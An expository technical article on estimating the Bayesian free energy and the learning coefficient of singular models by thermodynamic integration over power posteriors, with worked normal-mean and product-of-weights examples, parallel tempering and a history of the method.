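# Thermodynamic integration and power posteriors for estimating free energy and learning coefficients

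## What are the free energy and the learning coefficient?

Thermodynamic integration is a numerical method for computing the free energy of a Bayesian statistical model. The free energy is a single number for a given model and data set, and it is lower when the model and the assumptions its user made beforehand account better for the data. Statisticians use it to choose between models. The term "free energy" comes from physics, where the same kind of integral describes a system of particles at a given temperature. Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing*, trace most of the methods for computing it back to statistical mechanics. In models such as neural networks, the free energy also contains the learning coefficient, a measure of effective complexity that replaces the parameter count.

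### The free energy of a model

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w. The parameter may be a single number or the billions of weights in a neural network. The likelihood is the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under p(x|w), read as a function of w. The prior, φ(w), is a probability distribution over w that the user chooses before looking at the data. The posterior is the distribution of w given the data, and it equals the likelihood times the prior, divided by a constant that makes the total probability 1.

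That constant is the marginal likelihood Z, also called the evidence. It is the average of the likelihood over the prior, so Z is large only if the prior puts a fair share of its mass on parameters that fit the data. The free energy is F = −log Z, where log is the natural logarithm.

If two models are equally plausible before we see the data, then by Bayes' rule the odds of the first against the second afterward are Z1/Z2 = exp(F2 − F1). Statisticians call this ratio the Bayes factor. A gap of 3 in free energy means odds of about 20 to 1 for the model with the lower F.

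This comparison automatically penalizes complexity. Llorente and colleagues write Z as the highest likelihood the model can reach, times an "Occam factor" between 0 and 1. With one parameter and a flat prior, the Occam factor is the width of the likelihood's peak divided by the width of the prior. Extra parameters usually raise the best likelihood and shrink the Occam factor. F includes both effects, so there is no separate penalty to choose. But F depends heavily on the prior. Making a flat prior ten times wider adds log 10, or about 2.3, to F for every parameter that the data constrain tightly, even if the posterior barely changes.

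Some notation will hold from here on. The average loss is L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i|w), the negative log-likelihood per data point. The energy is the total loss, nL_n(w). The likelihood is then exp(−nL_n(w)), and

F = −log Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

Z(β) and F(β) = −log Z(β) are the evidence and free energy with the likelihood raised to a power β, the inverse temperature. F without an argument means F(1), written F_n when its dependence on the number of data points n matters. Two other conventions are common enough to cause mistakes. Most of the statistics literature reports the log evidence, log Z, which is −F, so higher values are better. Some papers, such as *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025), define F(β) as −(1/β) log Z(β), which matches the definition used here only at β = 1.

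### Regular and singular models

A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. Otherwise, it is singular. The Fisher information matrix measures how fast the distribution changes with each parameter.

The excess loss of a parameter w is L(w) − L(w0), where L(w) is the expected loss on new data and w0 is a parameter that minimises it. A regular example is a normal model with unknown mean μ and variance 1, fitted to n measurements from a distribution in that model whose true mean is 0. Its excess loss is μ²/2, a parabola with a single minimum, and its Fisher information is 1 everywhere. When n is large, the posterior is close to a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, centred on the best fit.

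If we now replace the mean with a product of two weights, w1·w2, and keep the true mean at 0, we get about the smallest possible neural network, with one weight into a hidden unit and one weight out of it. The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) give the same distribution, and the Fisher information matrix has determinant zero at every point. The excess loss is w1²w2²/2, which is zero whenever either weight is zero. Its minima therefore form a cross made of the two axes, a shape that a bell curve cannot match.

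Singular models are common. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, lists neural networks, normal mixtures, reduced rank regressions, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models as examples, and argues that any model with layers or hidden variables is singular.

### The learning coefficient as a volume

How much of the prior lies on parameters that are nearly as good as the best one? Let V(u) be the prior probability that the excess loss is below u. As u shrinks towards zero,

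V(u) ≈ c · u^λ · (−log u)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive whole number. This is the prior-weighted form that *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) uses. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, and m is its multiplicity. If the volume covers only the neighbourhood of one parameter, the exponent is the local learning coefficient, the version that researchers estimate for trained networks.

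When m = 1, halving the tolerance u multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so good parameters are plentiful when λ is small. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter when the permitted error halves.

The two examples are easy to work out with priors that are uniform between −1 and 1. For the normal mean, the excess loss is below u when |μ| < √(2u), so V(u) = √(2u), which gives λ = ½ and m = 1. Each further parameter of a regular model contributes another factor of √u, so a regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2.

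For the product of weights, the condition is |w1·w2| < s with s = √(2u). The probability that the product of two uniform numbers falls below s is s(1 − log s). The leading term is proportional to √u · (−log u), so λ = ½ again, but now m = 2. The logarithm appears because the product is small when either weight is tiny or when both are fairly small. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) makes this precise by treating the excess loss as a random variable under the prior. The negative logarithm of the loss is then, up to a constant, a sum of independent exponential variables, one for each weight, and m is the number of these variables that share the slowest rate of decay. The paper also finds λ = ½ for a small network with a curved activation function, w1·tanh(w2·x), when the true function is zero.

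λ also depends on the prior. If the prior is positive at the best parameters, a singular model of this kind has λ below d/2. But Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice built from the Fisher information, is zero at singularities, and Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that it makes λ at least d/2.

### From volume to free energy

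The step from V(u) to the free energy is short. Pull the factor exp(−nL_n(w0)) out of Z. What remains is the prior average of exp(−n × excess loss), if one ignores for a moment that the loss on a finite data set is random. That exponential is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is many times 1/n. So the average is roughly V(1/n), or c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives

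F_n = nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1).

The last term is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows, and it absorbs the constant c. The hard part of the proof is showing that the randomness in the data affects only this remainder. Watanabe's 2012 paper states the theorem under technical conditions, including a compact parameter space, an analytic log-likelihood ratio and a bound on how much that ratio varies from one data point to the next. The last condition holds if the model contains the true distribution or if the problem is regular. It can fail if the model is singular and doesn't contain the true distribution, as is the case for many models used in practice.

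Setting λ = d/2 and m = 1 removes the log log term and leaves nL_n(w0) + (d/2) log n. This is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, except that BIC uses the best-fitting parameter on the data in place of w0. In a regular model that swap changes the energy by a bounded amount, so it disappears into the remainder. (Software often prints BIC multiplied by two.)

The table below applies the formula at n = 10,000 to both examples and to a regular model with two separate means. All priors are uniform between −1 and 1. The last column gives the integral computed directly, with the random loss replaced by its average, so any difference between the last two columns comes only from the formula's approximation.

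| Model | λ | m | Prior probability of excess loss below 0.00005 | λ log n − (m−1) log log n | Direct integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One normal mean | ½ | 1 | 0.0100 | 4.61 | 4.38 |
| Two separate means | 1 | 1 | 0.0000785 | 9.21 | 8.76 |
| Product of two weights | ½ | 2 | 0.0561 | 2.38 | 2.72 |

BIC would add 9.21 to the product model's energy because the model has two parameters, but the correct figure is 2.72. This error would change the odds between the product model and another model by a factor of more than 600. The product model even has a smaller penalty than the single mean, because products of two numbers between −1 and 1 tend to land near zero, where the true value is. Even with ten thousand data points, the log log term cancels almost half of λ log n.

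The learning coefficient also affects prediction error. In the setting Hayashi and colleagues study, the expected loss of Bayesian predictions on new data exceeds the best possible loss by about λ/n.

### Why λ is rarely known on paper

One obstacle is that λ and m depend on the true distribution, which the user of a model doesn't know. If the true mean in the product model were ¼ instead of 0, the best parameters would lie on a smooth curve, w1·w2 = ¼, and m would drop from 2 to 1.

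The other obstacle is the algebra needed to find λ. If the excess loss is a single product of powers, w1^(2k1) · w2^(2k2) and so on, and the prior is proportional to w1^(h1) · w2^(h2) and so on, then λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of ratios equal to that minimum. A 1964 theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that a change of variables can always bring the excess loss into this form, piece by piece, but finding that change of variables can be hard. Watanabe works through a neural network example with only three parameters and excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. It requires four coordinate systems and gives λ = ¾, half of what the parameter count suggests.

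Mathematicians have worked out λ by hand for several families of models, including mixtures, reduced rank regression, Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks (networks without activation functions). *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) extends the work on deep linear networks to three-layer networks with ReLU units, a common activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs. There are few general methods. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds for three-layer networks with smooth activation functions. These bounds match the known values when the network has one input, but can be too high when it has more. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, present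 what they believe is the first algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables. Practical neural networks have far more than two parameters, so in most cases people have to estimate λ by sampling.

### Why an ordinary posterior sample is not enough

The standard way to sample a posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that step through the parameter space and, in the long run, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Because successive draws resemble each other, a chain's effective sample size, S, which is the number of independent draws that would give the same error, is smaller than the number of draws in the chain. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the example of a chain that needs about 20 steps to provide as much information as one independent draw, so 20,000 steps give S = 1,000.

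It would be convenient if such a sample also gave the free energy. The trouble is that MCMC typically works with ratios of posterior densities, and Z cancels out of every ratio. That is why the method can run without knowing Z, and it is also why the draws don't hand Z back. An exact identity shows what is missing:

F = (posterior average of the energy) + (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior).

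The divergence measures how far the data have moved the posterior away from the prior. The first term is easy to estimate from a sample, but for the normal mean in the table it accounts for only 0.5 of the 4.38 by which F exceeds the minimum energy. The other 3.88 is the divergence, and computing it requires the actual height of the posterior density, which again requires Z. Chib's method estimates this height at a single point, but Friel and Wyse (2011), in *Estimating the model evidence*, warn that it can run into difficulties with mixtures, hidden Markov models and other models whose parameters the data can't identify, which are singular models.

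The harmonic mean estimator is simple to compute but can be inaccurate. It averages 1/likelihood over posterior draws and inverts the result to estimate the marginal likelihood Z, because the exact posterior average of 1/likelihood is 1/Z. Friel and Wyse tested it on 100 simulated observations from a normal distribution, using a model with a known marginal likelihood and a million MCMC iterations per run. As they made the prior on the mean more diffuse, the true free energy, in the sign convention used here, rose from 155.95 to 160.54. The estimate was about 7 too low at the start and fell slightly, from 148.85 to 148.33, because the posterior, and therefore the draws, hardly changed. The average of 1/likelihood depends on parameters with very low likelihood, which the prior covers but a posterior sample almost never reaches.

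Sampling from the prior has the opposite problem. With two separate means and 10,000 data points, only about one prior draw in 12,700 has an excess loss below 0.00005, and that fraction shrinks with every added parameter. Neither the prior nor the posterior is much use alone, so we also sample from distributions between them, in which the likelihood is raised to a power between 0 and 1.

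## How does an integral over temperature give the free energy?

Raising the likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1 gives the power posterior,

p_β(w) = exp(−βnL_n(w)) φ(w) / Z(β), where Z(β) = ∫ exp(−βnL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

The power posterior is the prior at β = 0, where the data have no influence, and the ordinary posterior at β = 1. In between, the likelihood's peaks stay in the same places but are flatter, so the distribution spreads over parameters that fit the data less well. In physics, a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), in suitable units, so β corresponds to 1/T.

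Thermodynamic integration starts from the known value of F(β) = −log Z(β) at the prior and integrates its rate of change over β to get its value at the posterior. This works because the rate of change is an average that MCMC can estimate.

### The identity

At β = 0 the exponential equals 1 everywhere, so Z(0) = ∫ φ(w) dw = 1 and F(0) = 0.

By the chain rule,

dF/dβ = −Z′(β)/Z(β).

Since β appears only in the exponent, differentiating under the integral sign brings down a factor of −nL_n(w):

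Z′(β) = −∫ nL_n(w) exp(−βnL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

Dividing by −Z(β) turns the weights inside the integral into the power posterior:

dF/dβ = ∫ nL_n(w) p_β(w) dw = E_β[nL_n(w)].

Here E_β denotes an average under the power posterior. This average energy, as a function of β, is the integrand. Because F(0) = 0, integrating it from 0 to 1 gives the free energy:

F = ∫₀¹ E_β[nL_n(w)] dβ.

Thermodynamic integration replaces an integral over every parameter of the model with an integral over a single number, the temperature. As Hurn (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Power Posteriors +*, this integration is easy, but each value of the integrand requires its own sampling run.

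Differentiating once more, with the quotient rule, gives the slope of the integrand:

d²F/dβ² = −E_β[(nL_n(w))²] + (E_β[nL_n(w)])² = −Var_β[nL_n(w)].

A variance can't be negative, so the integrand never increases with β. It strictly decreases unless every parameter the prior allows has the same energy. Intuitively, a higher β moves probability towards parameters with lower energy.

F therefore lies between the average energy under the posterior, which is the curve's height at β = 1, and the average under the prior, which is its height at β = 0. The area between the curve and a horizontal line through its β = 1 endpoint is the divergence from the prior to the posterior, which a posterior sample alone doesn't give.

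### The algorithm

In practice, one estimates the curve at a finite number of points and joins them up.

1. Choose a temperature ladder 0 = β_0 < β_1 < … < β_K = 1.
2. At each β_k, run an MCMC chain on the power posterior and discard the early draws, which still depend on the starting point. In most MCMC code, the only change needed is to multiply the log-likelihood by β_k.
3. Average the energy nL_n(w) over the remaining draws. Call the result Ê_k.
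4. Apply the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the area underneath: F ≈ Σ (β_k − β_(k−1)) (Ê_k + Ê_(k−1))/2, with the sum running from k = 1 to K.

Step 3 introduces sampling error because each chain is finite, and step 4 introduces discretisation error because it approximates the true curve with straight lines. The draws also give the variance of the energy at each temperature, and therefore the slope of the curve, without further sampling.

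### A normal mean, worked in full

*Marginal likelihood estimation via power posteriors* (Friel and Pettitt, 2008) illustrated the method with a model that can be solved exactly. The data y_1, …, y_n are independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean w and variance 1, and the prior on w is normal with mean m and variance v. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2016) gives the integrand and the evidence in closed form.

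Write ȳ for the average of the data. The energy splits into two parts:

nL_n(w) = E_min + (n/2)(w − ȳ)², where E_min = (n/2) log 2π + ½ Σ(y_i − ȳ)².

E_min is the energy at the best-fitting parameter, w = ȳ. The rest is quadratic in w, so the power posterior is also normal, with

mean (nβȳ + m/v)/(nβ + 1/v) and variance 1/(nβ + 1/v).

These are the formulas for an ordinary posterior with βn observations instead of n, so lowering β has the same effect here as having fewer observations with the same average.

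To find the average energy, we need the average of (w − ȳ)², which is the squared distance between the power posterior's mean and ȳ, plus the power posterior's variance. This gives

E_β[nL_n(w)] = E_min + (n/2)(m − ȳ)²/(1 + nvβ)² + (n/2)v/(1 + nvβ).

Each term is easy to integrate from 0 to 1:

F = E_min + n(m − ȳ)²/(2(1 + nv)) + ½ log(1 + nv).

Computing the marginal likelihood directly gives the same expression. The middle term penalises a prior centred away from the data, and the last term penalises a wide prior.

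Suppose n = 100, ȳ = 0.1, the squared deviations from ȳ sum to 99, and the prior has m = 0 and v = 10. Then E_min = 141.39. The table shows the average excess energy (the curve's height above E_min) and the accumulated area between the curve and E_min.

| β | Standard deviation of the power posterior | Average excess energy | Area from 0 to β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 500.5 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 2.24 | 250.1 | 0.35 |
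| 0.01 | 0.95 | 45.5 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 4.95 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 3.45 |

The free energy is 141.39 + 3.45 = 144.85, with each number rounded to two decimal places. Two-thirds of the area above E_min lies in the first tenth of the interval, and half of it lies below β = 0.031.

### Why the β = 0 end is delicate

The slope of the curve in this example is −501,000 at β = 0 and about −0.5 at β = 1. Even with the curve's exact height at eleven equally spaced temperatures, the trapezoid rule gives an area of 26.5 instead of 3.45. Almost all of the error comes from the first interval, where a straight line runs from 500.5 down to 4.95. Eleven temperatures crowded towards zero, at the fifth powers of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, give 3.94. The choice of temperatures therefore matters a great deal, even without sampling noise.

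A vaguer prior makes the problem worse. Raising v from 10 to 1,000 makes the prior ten times as wide and increases the excess energy at β = 0 a hundredfold, to about 50,000, but F rises by only 2.3. The curve becomes a taller, thinner spike with slightly more area. Sampling also gets harder, because the energy varies widely from one prior draw to the next. Friel and colleagues compared thermodynamic integration in this model with an idealised estimator that uses one well-chosen temperature above zero. As the prior widened, the variance of thermodynamic integration grew relative to that of the idealised estimator. They attribute this to the expectation at β = 0.

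The method fails in the limit of an infinitely wide prior. A flat prior over the whole real line is improper, meaning that its total mass, Z(0), is infinite. F(0) = 0 therefore no longer holds, and the integral has no starting value. In the normal-mean model, the excess energy becomes 1/(2β), and the area under that curve down to β = 0 is infinite. The failure is easy to miss because the power posterior is still a normal distribution at every β above zero and the chains run without trouble. An improper prior can also be multiplied by any constant without changing the posterior, but this multiplies the marginal likelihood by the same constant, so the free energy has no definite value.

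Even with a proper prior, the average energy at β = 0 can be infinite. This happens in the normal-mean model when the prior has very heavy tails, as a Cauchy distribution does. The area under the curve is still finite, because the average energy grows only like 1/√β as β approaches zero, but the trapezoid rule needs a finite height at its first point.

The integral also fails when some parameters make the observed data impossible, because their likelihood is zero and their energy is infinite. *Target-aware Bayesian inference via generalized thermodynamic integration* (Llorente, Martino and Delgado, 2025) therefore requires the likelihood to be positive wherever the prior is. Suppose half of the prior's mass lies on parameters that rule out the data. As soon as β is above zero, the power posterior excludes that half, so Z drops from 1 to ½. An integral that starts just above zero leaves out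 this drop and gives a free energy too low by log 2, or about 0.69.

### Parallel tempering

Sampling is also difficult near β = 1, but for a different reason. In the product model w1·w2 from the previous section, with priors uniform between −1 and 1 and a true mean of ¼, the best parameters form two separate curves, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. A chain that takes small steps can only move between the curves by passing through a point where one weight is zero, and the excess loss there is (¼)²/2 = 1/32. With 10,000 data points, this creates a barrier of about 312 units of energy. At β = 1, the density at the top of the barrier is lower by a factor of about e^312, so the chain will almost never cross. At β = 0.01, the factor is only about e^3.1, or 23, and the chain crosses often.

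Parallel tempering, which physicists also call exchange Monte Carlo, lets the cold chains benefit from the movement of the hot ones. It runs all the chains on the ladder at the same time. Every so often, it proposes that two neighbouring chains, at inverse temperatures β_i and β_j, swap their current parameters w_i and w_j. It accepts the swap with probability

min{1, exp[(β_i − β_j)(nL_n(w_i) − nL_n(w_j))]}.

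This is the usual Metropolis acceptance rule, applied to all the chains as one joint system. The priors and the unknown constants Z(β_i) and Z(β_j) cancel, leaving only two energies that the chains have already computed. The swap always goes ahead if the colder chain has the higher energy, and otherwise goes ahead some of the time. For example, if the chain at β = 0.6 has energy 142 and its neighbour at β = 0.5 has energy 145, the swap probability is exp(−0.3), or 0.74.

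When a hot chain finds a parameter on the far side of a barrier, swaps can therefore pass it down the ladder to β = 1. The swaps leave each chain's target distribution unchanged, so the average energy at each temperature is still the quantity the trapezoid rule uses.

In ordinary posterior sampling, the hot chains take extra computation and the user discards their draws. Thermodynamic integration needs draws at every temperature anyway, so swapping between chains adds little computation. The swaps require neighbouring chains to have overlapping energy ranges, which further constrains the temperature ladder, and they make the errors at different temperatures depend on one another.

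In the product model, the two pieces are mirror images with the same energies, so a chain stuck in one of them would still give the right average. The swaps matter for the free energy estimate when separate regions differ in energy or volume, and the user usually can't tell in advance whether they do.

### From fluid mixtures to Bayes factors

The American chemist John Kirkwood introduced the idea in the 1930s. His paper *Statistical Mechanics of Fluid Mixtures* (1935) deals with chemical potentials, which measure how the free energy of a gas mixture or liquid solution changes as one adds more of a component. According to *The dawn of alchemical free-energy methods in biomolecular simulations* (2025), Kirkwood used a "coupling parameter" that runs from 0 to 1 and gradually changes the interactions between molecules from those of one system to those of another. To get the free energy difference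 between the two systems, one averages the derivative of the energy with respect to this parameter, then integrates that average from 0 to 1. Chemists write the coupling parameter as λ, the same symbol used for the unrelated learning coefficient. In the Bayesian version, the parameter multiplies the whole energy and so acts as an inverse temperature.

Statisticians came to the method late. Gelman and Meng (1998), in *Simulating Normalizing Constants*, recount that Yosihiko Ogata apparently rediscovered it in 1989 as a way to compute high-dimensional integrals, and that they too had started from scratch before learning of the earlier work. They developed a general theory called path sampling, in which any smooth path between two unnormalised distributions gives an identity of the same form, with the energy replaced by minus the derivative of the log density along the path. Raising the likelihood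 to a power gives one such path, the "geometric" path from the prior to the posterior.

Gelman and Meng also showed that the geometric path is not, in general, the most efficient. With the best possible path, n independent draws would estimate the log ratio of the two constants with a variance of at most π²/n, however far apart the distributions are. But that path depends on the constants being estimated, and they doubted that anyone could reach this bound in practice. The geometric path has the advantage that existing samplers can follow it with almost no new code.

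Eight years later, *Computing Bayes Factors Using Thermodynamic Integration* (Lartillot and Philippe, 2006) brought the method to evolutionary biology, where researchers had been comparing models with the harmonic mean estimator. Lartillot and Philippe tested the methods on a normal model with 100 parameters whose exact free energy is 230.76. With a million independent draws per estimate, thermodynamic integration gave 230.78 on average over ten runs, with a standard error of 0.02. The harmonic mean gave 77.6, and a plain average of the likelihood over prior draws gave 2,353. Underestimating the free energy as the harmonic mean did favours models with more parameters, and Lartillot and Philippe suspected that this explained some puzzling published results in which complex models had done too well. Their test was easier than most real problems because they could draw independent samples at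 every temperature.

They also introduced a single-chain version in which β rises in tiny steps from 0 to 1 while the chain runs. The chain always lags slightly behind the current temperature, so the energies recorded on the way up are too high, and so is the estimated free energy. Running the chain back from 1 to 0 gives an error in the opposite direction. If the error from the lag is larger than the sampling error, the two estimates bracket the true value.

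Their other innovation is a path that avoids the prior. A Bayes factor depends only on the difference between two free energies, so the path can run directly from one model's posterior to the other's. Lartillot and Philippe compared two models of protein evolution on sequences from 30 species of bacteria, one in which all sites evolve at the same rate and one in which the rate varies. Two separate integrations gave free energies of 10,309.0 and 9,922.1, a difference of 386.9. The direct path gave 386.7. Grzegorczyk, Aderhold and Husmeier (2017), in *Targeting Bayes factors with direct-path non-equilibrium thermodynamic integration*, developed this approach further and found that it substantially reduced the variance of the estimates, because much of the noise in the standard method comes from temperatures near the prior. The direct path gives only the difference between two models, though,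 so it can't replace the full curve when one needs the free energy of a single model.

Friel and Pettitt named the power posterior and presented the method to statisticians as a general tool for comparing models. They used the trapezoid rule with a ladder of fifth powers like the one above, whereas Lartillot and Philippe had spaced their temperatures evenly. Grzegorczyk and colleagues credit Friel and Pettitt, along with Calderhead and Girolami in 2009, with popularizing the method in statistics by combining it with parallel tempering. Friel and Pettitt said their approach needed very little tuning, which seems optimistic given how sensitive the normal-mean example is to the ladder. In 2016, Hurn still listed the choice of temperatures as an open question.

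### Averages other than the free energy

The same identity can compute ordinary posterior averages. If f(w) is a positive function, its posterior average is a ratio of two normalising constants: the integral of f times the unnormalised posterior, divided by the integral of the unnormalised posterior alone. In their 2025 paper, Llorente and colleagues connect the two with a path on which f, rather than the likelihood, is raised to the power β:

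log E_post[f(w)] = ∫₀¹ E_β[log f(w)] dβ.

E_post is the posterior average, and E_β is now an average under the distribution proportional to f(w)^β times the posterior. If f takes both signs, the method splits it into positive and negative parts, estimates a ratio for each, and subtracts the second ratio from the first. Each part is zero over some region, where its logarithm is minus infinity, so the split needs care.

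This is worth the extra computation when f is largest where the posterior has very little mass. Suppose the posterior is a standard normal distribution and f(w) = exp(4w). The exact average of f is e^8, or about 2,981, and it comes mostly from values of w near 4, which posterior draws almost never reach. A plain average would need about 890 million independent draws for a relative standard error of 10%. On the path, the distribution at β is normal with mean 4β and variance 1, so the average of log f is 16β. The integral of this straight line from 0 to 1 is 8, the log of the exact average, and the trapezoid rule computes it exactly. About 800 independent draws at each end of the path give the same accuracy as the plain average. The example is unusually favourable because the integrand is a straight line. The user also has to know f before sampling and run new chains for each new f.

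## What does the integrand say about the learning coefficient?

Thermodynamic integration uses only the area under the curve of average energy against β, but in a singular model the shape of the curve is also useful. Over most of the range of β, the curve lies about λ/β above the energy of the best parameter. Integrating this excess gives the λ log n term in the free energy. The sampling runs used to estimate F can therefore also be used to estimate λ.

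For simplicity, we first ignore the randomness of a finite data set, so the energy of a parameter w is exactly n times its expected loss, nL(w). We include the randomness below, where it changes the curve near β = 1.

### Why the height is λ/β

Suppose the multiplicity is 1. The prior probability that the excess loss is below u is then about c·u^λ when u is small, so u has density cλu^(λ−1). Pull the factor exp(−βnL(w0)) out of Z(β), as in the derivation of F_n. What remains is the prior average of exp(−nβu):

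∫ exp(−nβu) · cλu^(λ−1) du ≈ c · Γ(λ+1) · (nβ)^(−λ).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(λ+1) = λ! when λ is a whole number. The formula treats the power law as if it held for every u up to infinity. This does little harm when nβ is large, because the exponential is then tiny except at small u. Taking minus the logarithm gives

F(β) ≈ βnL(w0) + λ log(nβ) − log(cΓ(λ+1)),

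and the derivative with respect to β is the integrand:

E_β[nL(w)] ≈ nL(w0) + λ/β.

The constant c depends on how spread out the prior is. It affects the free energy, but it drops out when we differentiate, so it doesn't change the height of this part of the curve.

The regular case is an example of the equipartition theorem from physics, under which each direction with a quadratic energy has an average energy of half the temperature, or 1/(2β). A regular model with d parameters has d such directions, so its average excess energy is d/(2β). In a singular model, λ replaces d/2.

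The area under λ/β between two inverse temperatures a and b is λ log(b/a). Increasing β by a factor of e anywhere on the plateau therefore adds λ to the free energy, and increasing it by a factor of 10 adds 2.3λ. Going from β = 1/n to β = 1 adds λ log n. The normal-mean example in the previous section has λ = ½, so each factor of 10 should add about 1.15. The area there grew by 1.11 between β = 0.01 and 0.1, and by 1.14 between 0.1 and 1.

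Apart from the term with L(w0), n and β appear in F(β) only through their product, so lowering β is like having less data, as it was for the normal mean. *Learning Capacity* (2023) uses this correspondence to define an effective dimension for a model. It replaces the inverse temperature with the number of samples N, treats the test loss as the average energy, and multiplies N² by the rate at which that loss falls as N grows. If the test loss approaches its limit as λ/N, the effective dimension is λ.

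### The power-law model, solved exactly

The law λ/β can't hold all the way down to β = 0, where it would be infinite. To see where it begins, take a model in which the power law is exact: the prior probability that the excess loss is below u equals u^λ for every u between 0 and 1. Set the smallest loss to zero and write x = nβ. Then

Z(β) = λ · x^(−λ) · γ(λ, x), and

β × average excess energy = λ − x^λ · e^(−x) / γ(λ, x),

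where γ(λ, x) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(λ−1)·e^(−t) from 0 to x. The table shows the case λ = ½ and n = 1,000.

| β | nβ | Average excess energy | β × average excess energy | Area from 0 to β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 333.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 324.5 | 0.032 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 253.7 | 0.254 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 50.0 | 0.500 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 5.0 | 0.500 | 2.42 |
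| 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 3.57 |

Below β = 1/n, the power posterior stays close to the prior. Even the worst parameter has an excess energy of only n, so the tempered likelihood reduces its weight by at most a factor of e. The curve therefore stays close to the prior's average excess energy, nλ/(λ+1). The area under this part of the curve is 0.29 for any n, because it depends only on the product nβ.

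The plateau then begins quickly, because the correction to λ shrinks like e^(−x). For λ = ½, β times the average excess energy is 0.45 at nβ = 3 and 0.49 at nβ = 5, and it stays flat from there to β = 1.

Up to a negligible term, the free energy is

F = λ log n − log Γ(λ+1).

With λ = ½ and n = 1,000, this is 3.45 + 0.12 = 3.57, and F/log n is 0.517. The extra 0.12 is the 0.29 added by the prior-dominated range minus 0.17 because the curve runs below λ/β for a short stretch after β = 1/n.

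For larger λ, the correction is bigger and has the opposite sign. With λ = 10 and n = 1,000, λ log n is 69.1 but F is only 54.0. The plateau starts around β = (λ+1)/n, or 0.011 here, instead of 1/n, because λ/β can't exceed the prior's average excess energy. If λ is larger than n, the curve has no plateau below β = 1. The description "well above 1/n" is therefore safe only when λ is small.

### How the energy varies at one temperature

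The same calculation gives the whole distribution of the energy, as well as its average. Write s for the excess energy of a draw. On the plateau, the prior contributes a factor s^(λ−1) to the density of s, and the tempered likelihood contributes exp(−βs). The product is a Gamma distribution with shape λ and rate β, which has

mean λ/β and variance λ/β².

We can recover λ as β times the mean or as β² times the variance. In physics, β² times the variance of the energy is the heat capacity, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1, so the learning coefficient of a statistical model is its heat capacity on the plateau.

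The standard deviation is the mean divided by √λ, so when λ is small, the energies of the draws vary widely relative to their mean. In the table's model at β = 0.01, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 71. About 68% of draws fall below the mean, and a minority with high energies pull it up. When λ = 10, the standard deviation is about a third of the mean.

### How multiplicity bends the plateau

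If the multiplicity m is more than 1, F(β) gains a term −(m−1) log log(nβ). Differentiating this gives

β × average excess energy ≈ λ − (m−1)/log(nβ).

The plateau now lies below λ and rises towards it very slowly.

Take the excess loss w1²w2², with both weights uniform between 0 and 1. This is the product model from the first section without the factor of ½, and it still has λ = ½ and m = 2. The prior probability that the excess loss is below u is √u · (1 − ½ log u). For large nβ, the integral gives

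Z(β) ≈ ¼ · √(π/(nβ)) · (log(nβ) + 1.96), and

β × average excess energy ≈ ½ − 1/(log(nβ) + 1.96).

The number 1.96 is Euler's constant plus 2 log 2. The second formula gives 0.39 at nβ = 10³, 0.41 at 10⁴ and 0.44 at 10⁶. It doesn't reach 0.49 until nβ is about 10⁴³.

This bend would be hard to notice in practice, because the reading moves by only 0.02 between nβ = 10³ and 10⁴, and a little sampling noise would hide that. Someone who plotted β times the excess energy would see an apparent plateau and conclude that λ is about 0.4. A flat stretch is evidence that the prior no longer dominates, but it doesn't show that the reading has reached λ.

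The effect on the energy at any one temperature can still be small. Watanabe's 2012 theorem on singular models covers inverse temperatures of the form β0/log n, with β0 constant. At these temperatures, the bend lowers the average energy by about (m−1)/β0, which is part of the theorem's bounded remainder. But integrated over the whole plateau, the reductions total (m−1) log log n, which grows with n.

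### The cold end and the singular fluctuation

With real data, the power posterior gives more weight to parameters that fit the noise in the sample. This lowers the average energy below the noise-free curve, and the effect matters most near β = 1, where the excess energy is already small.

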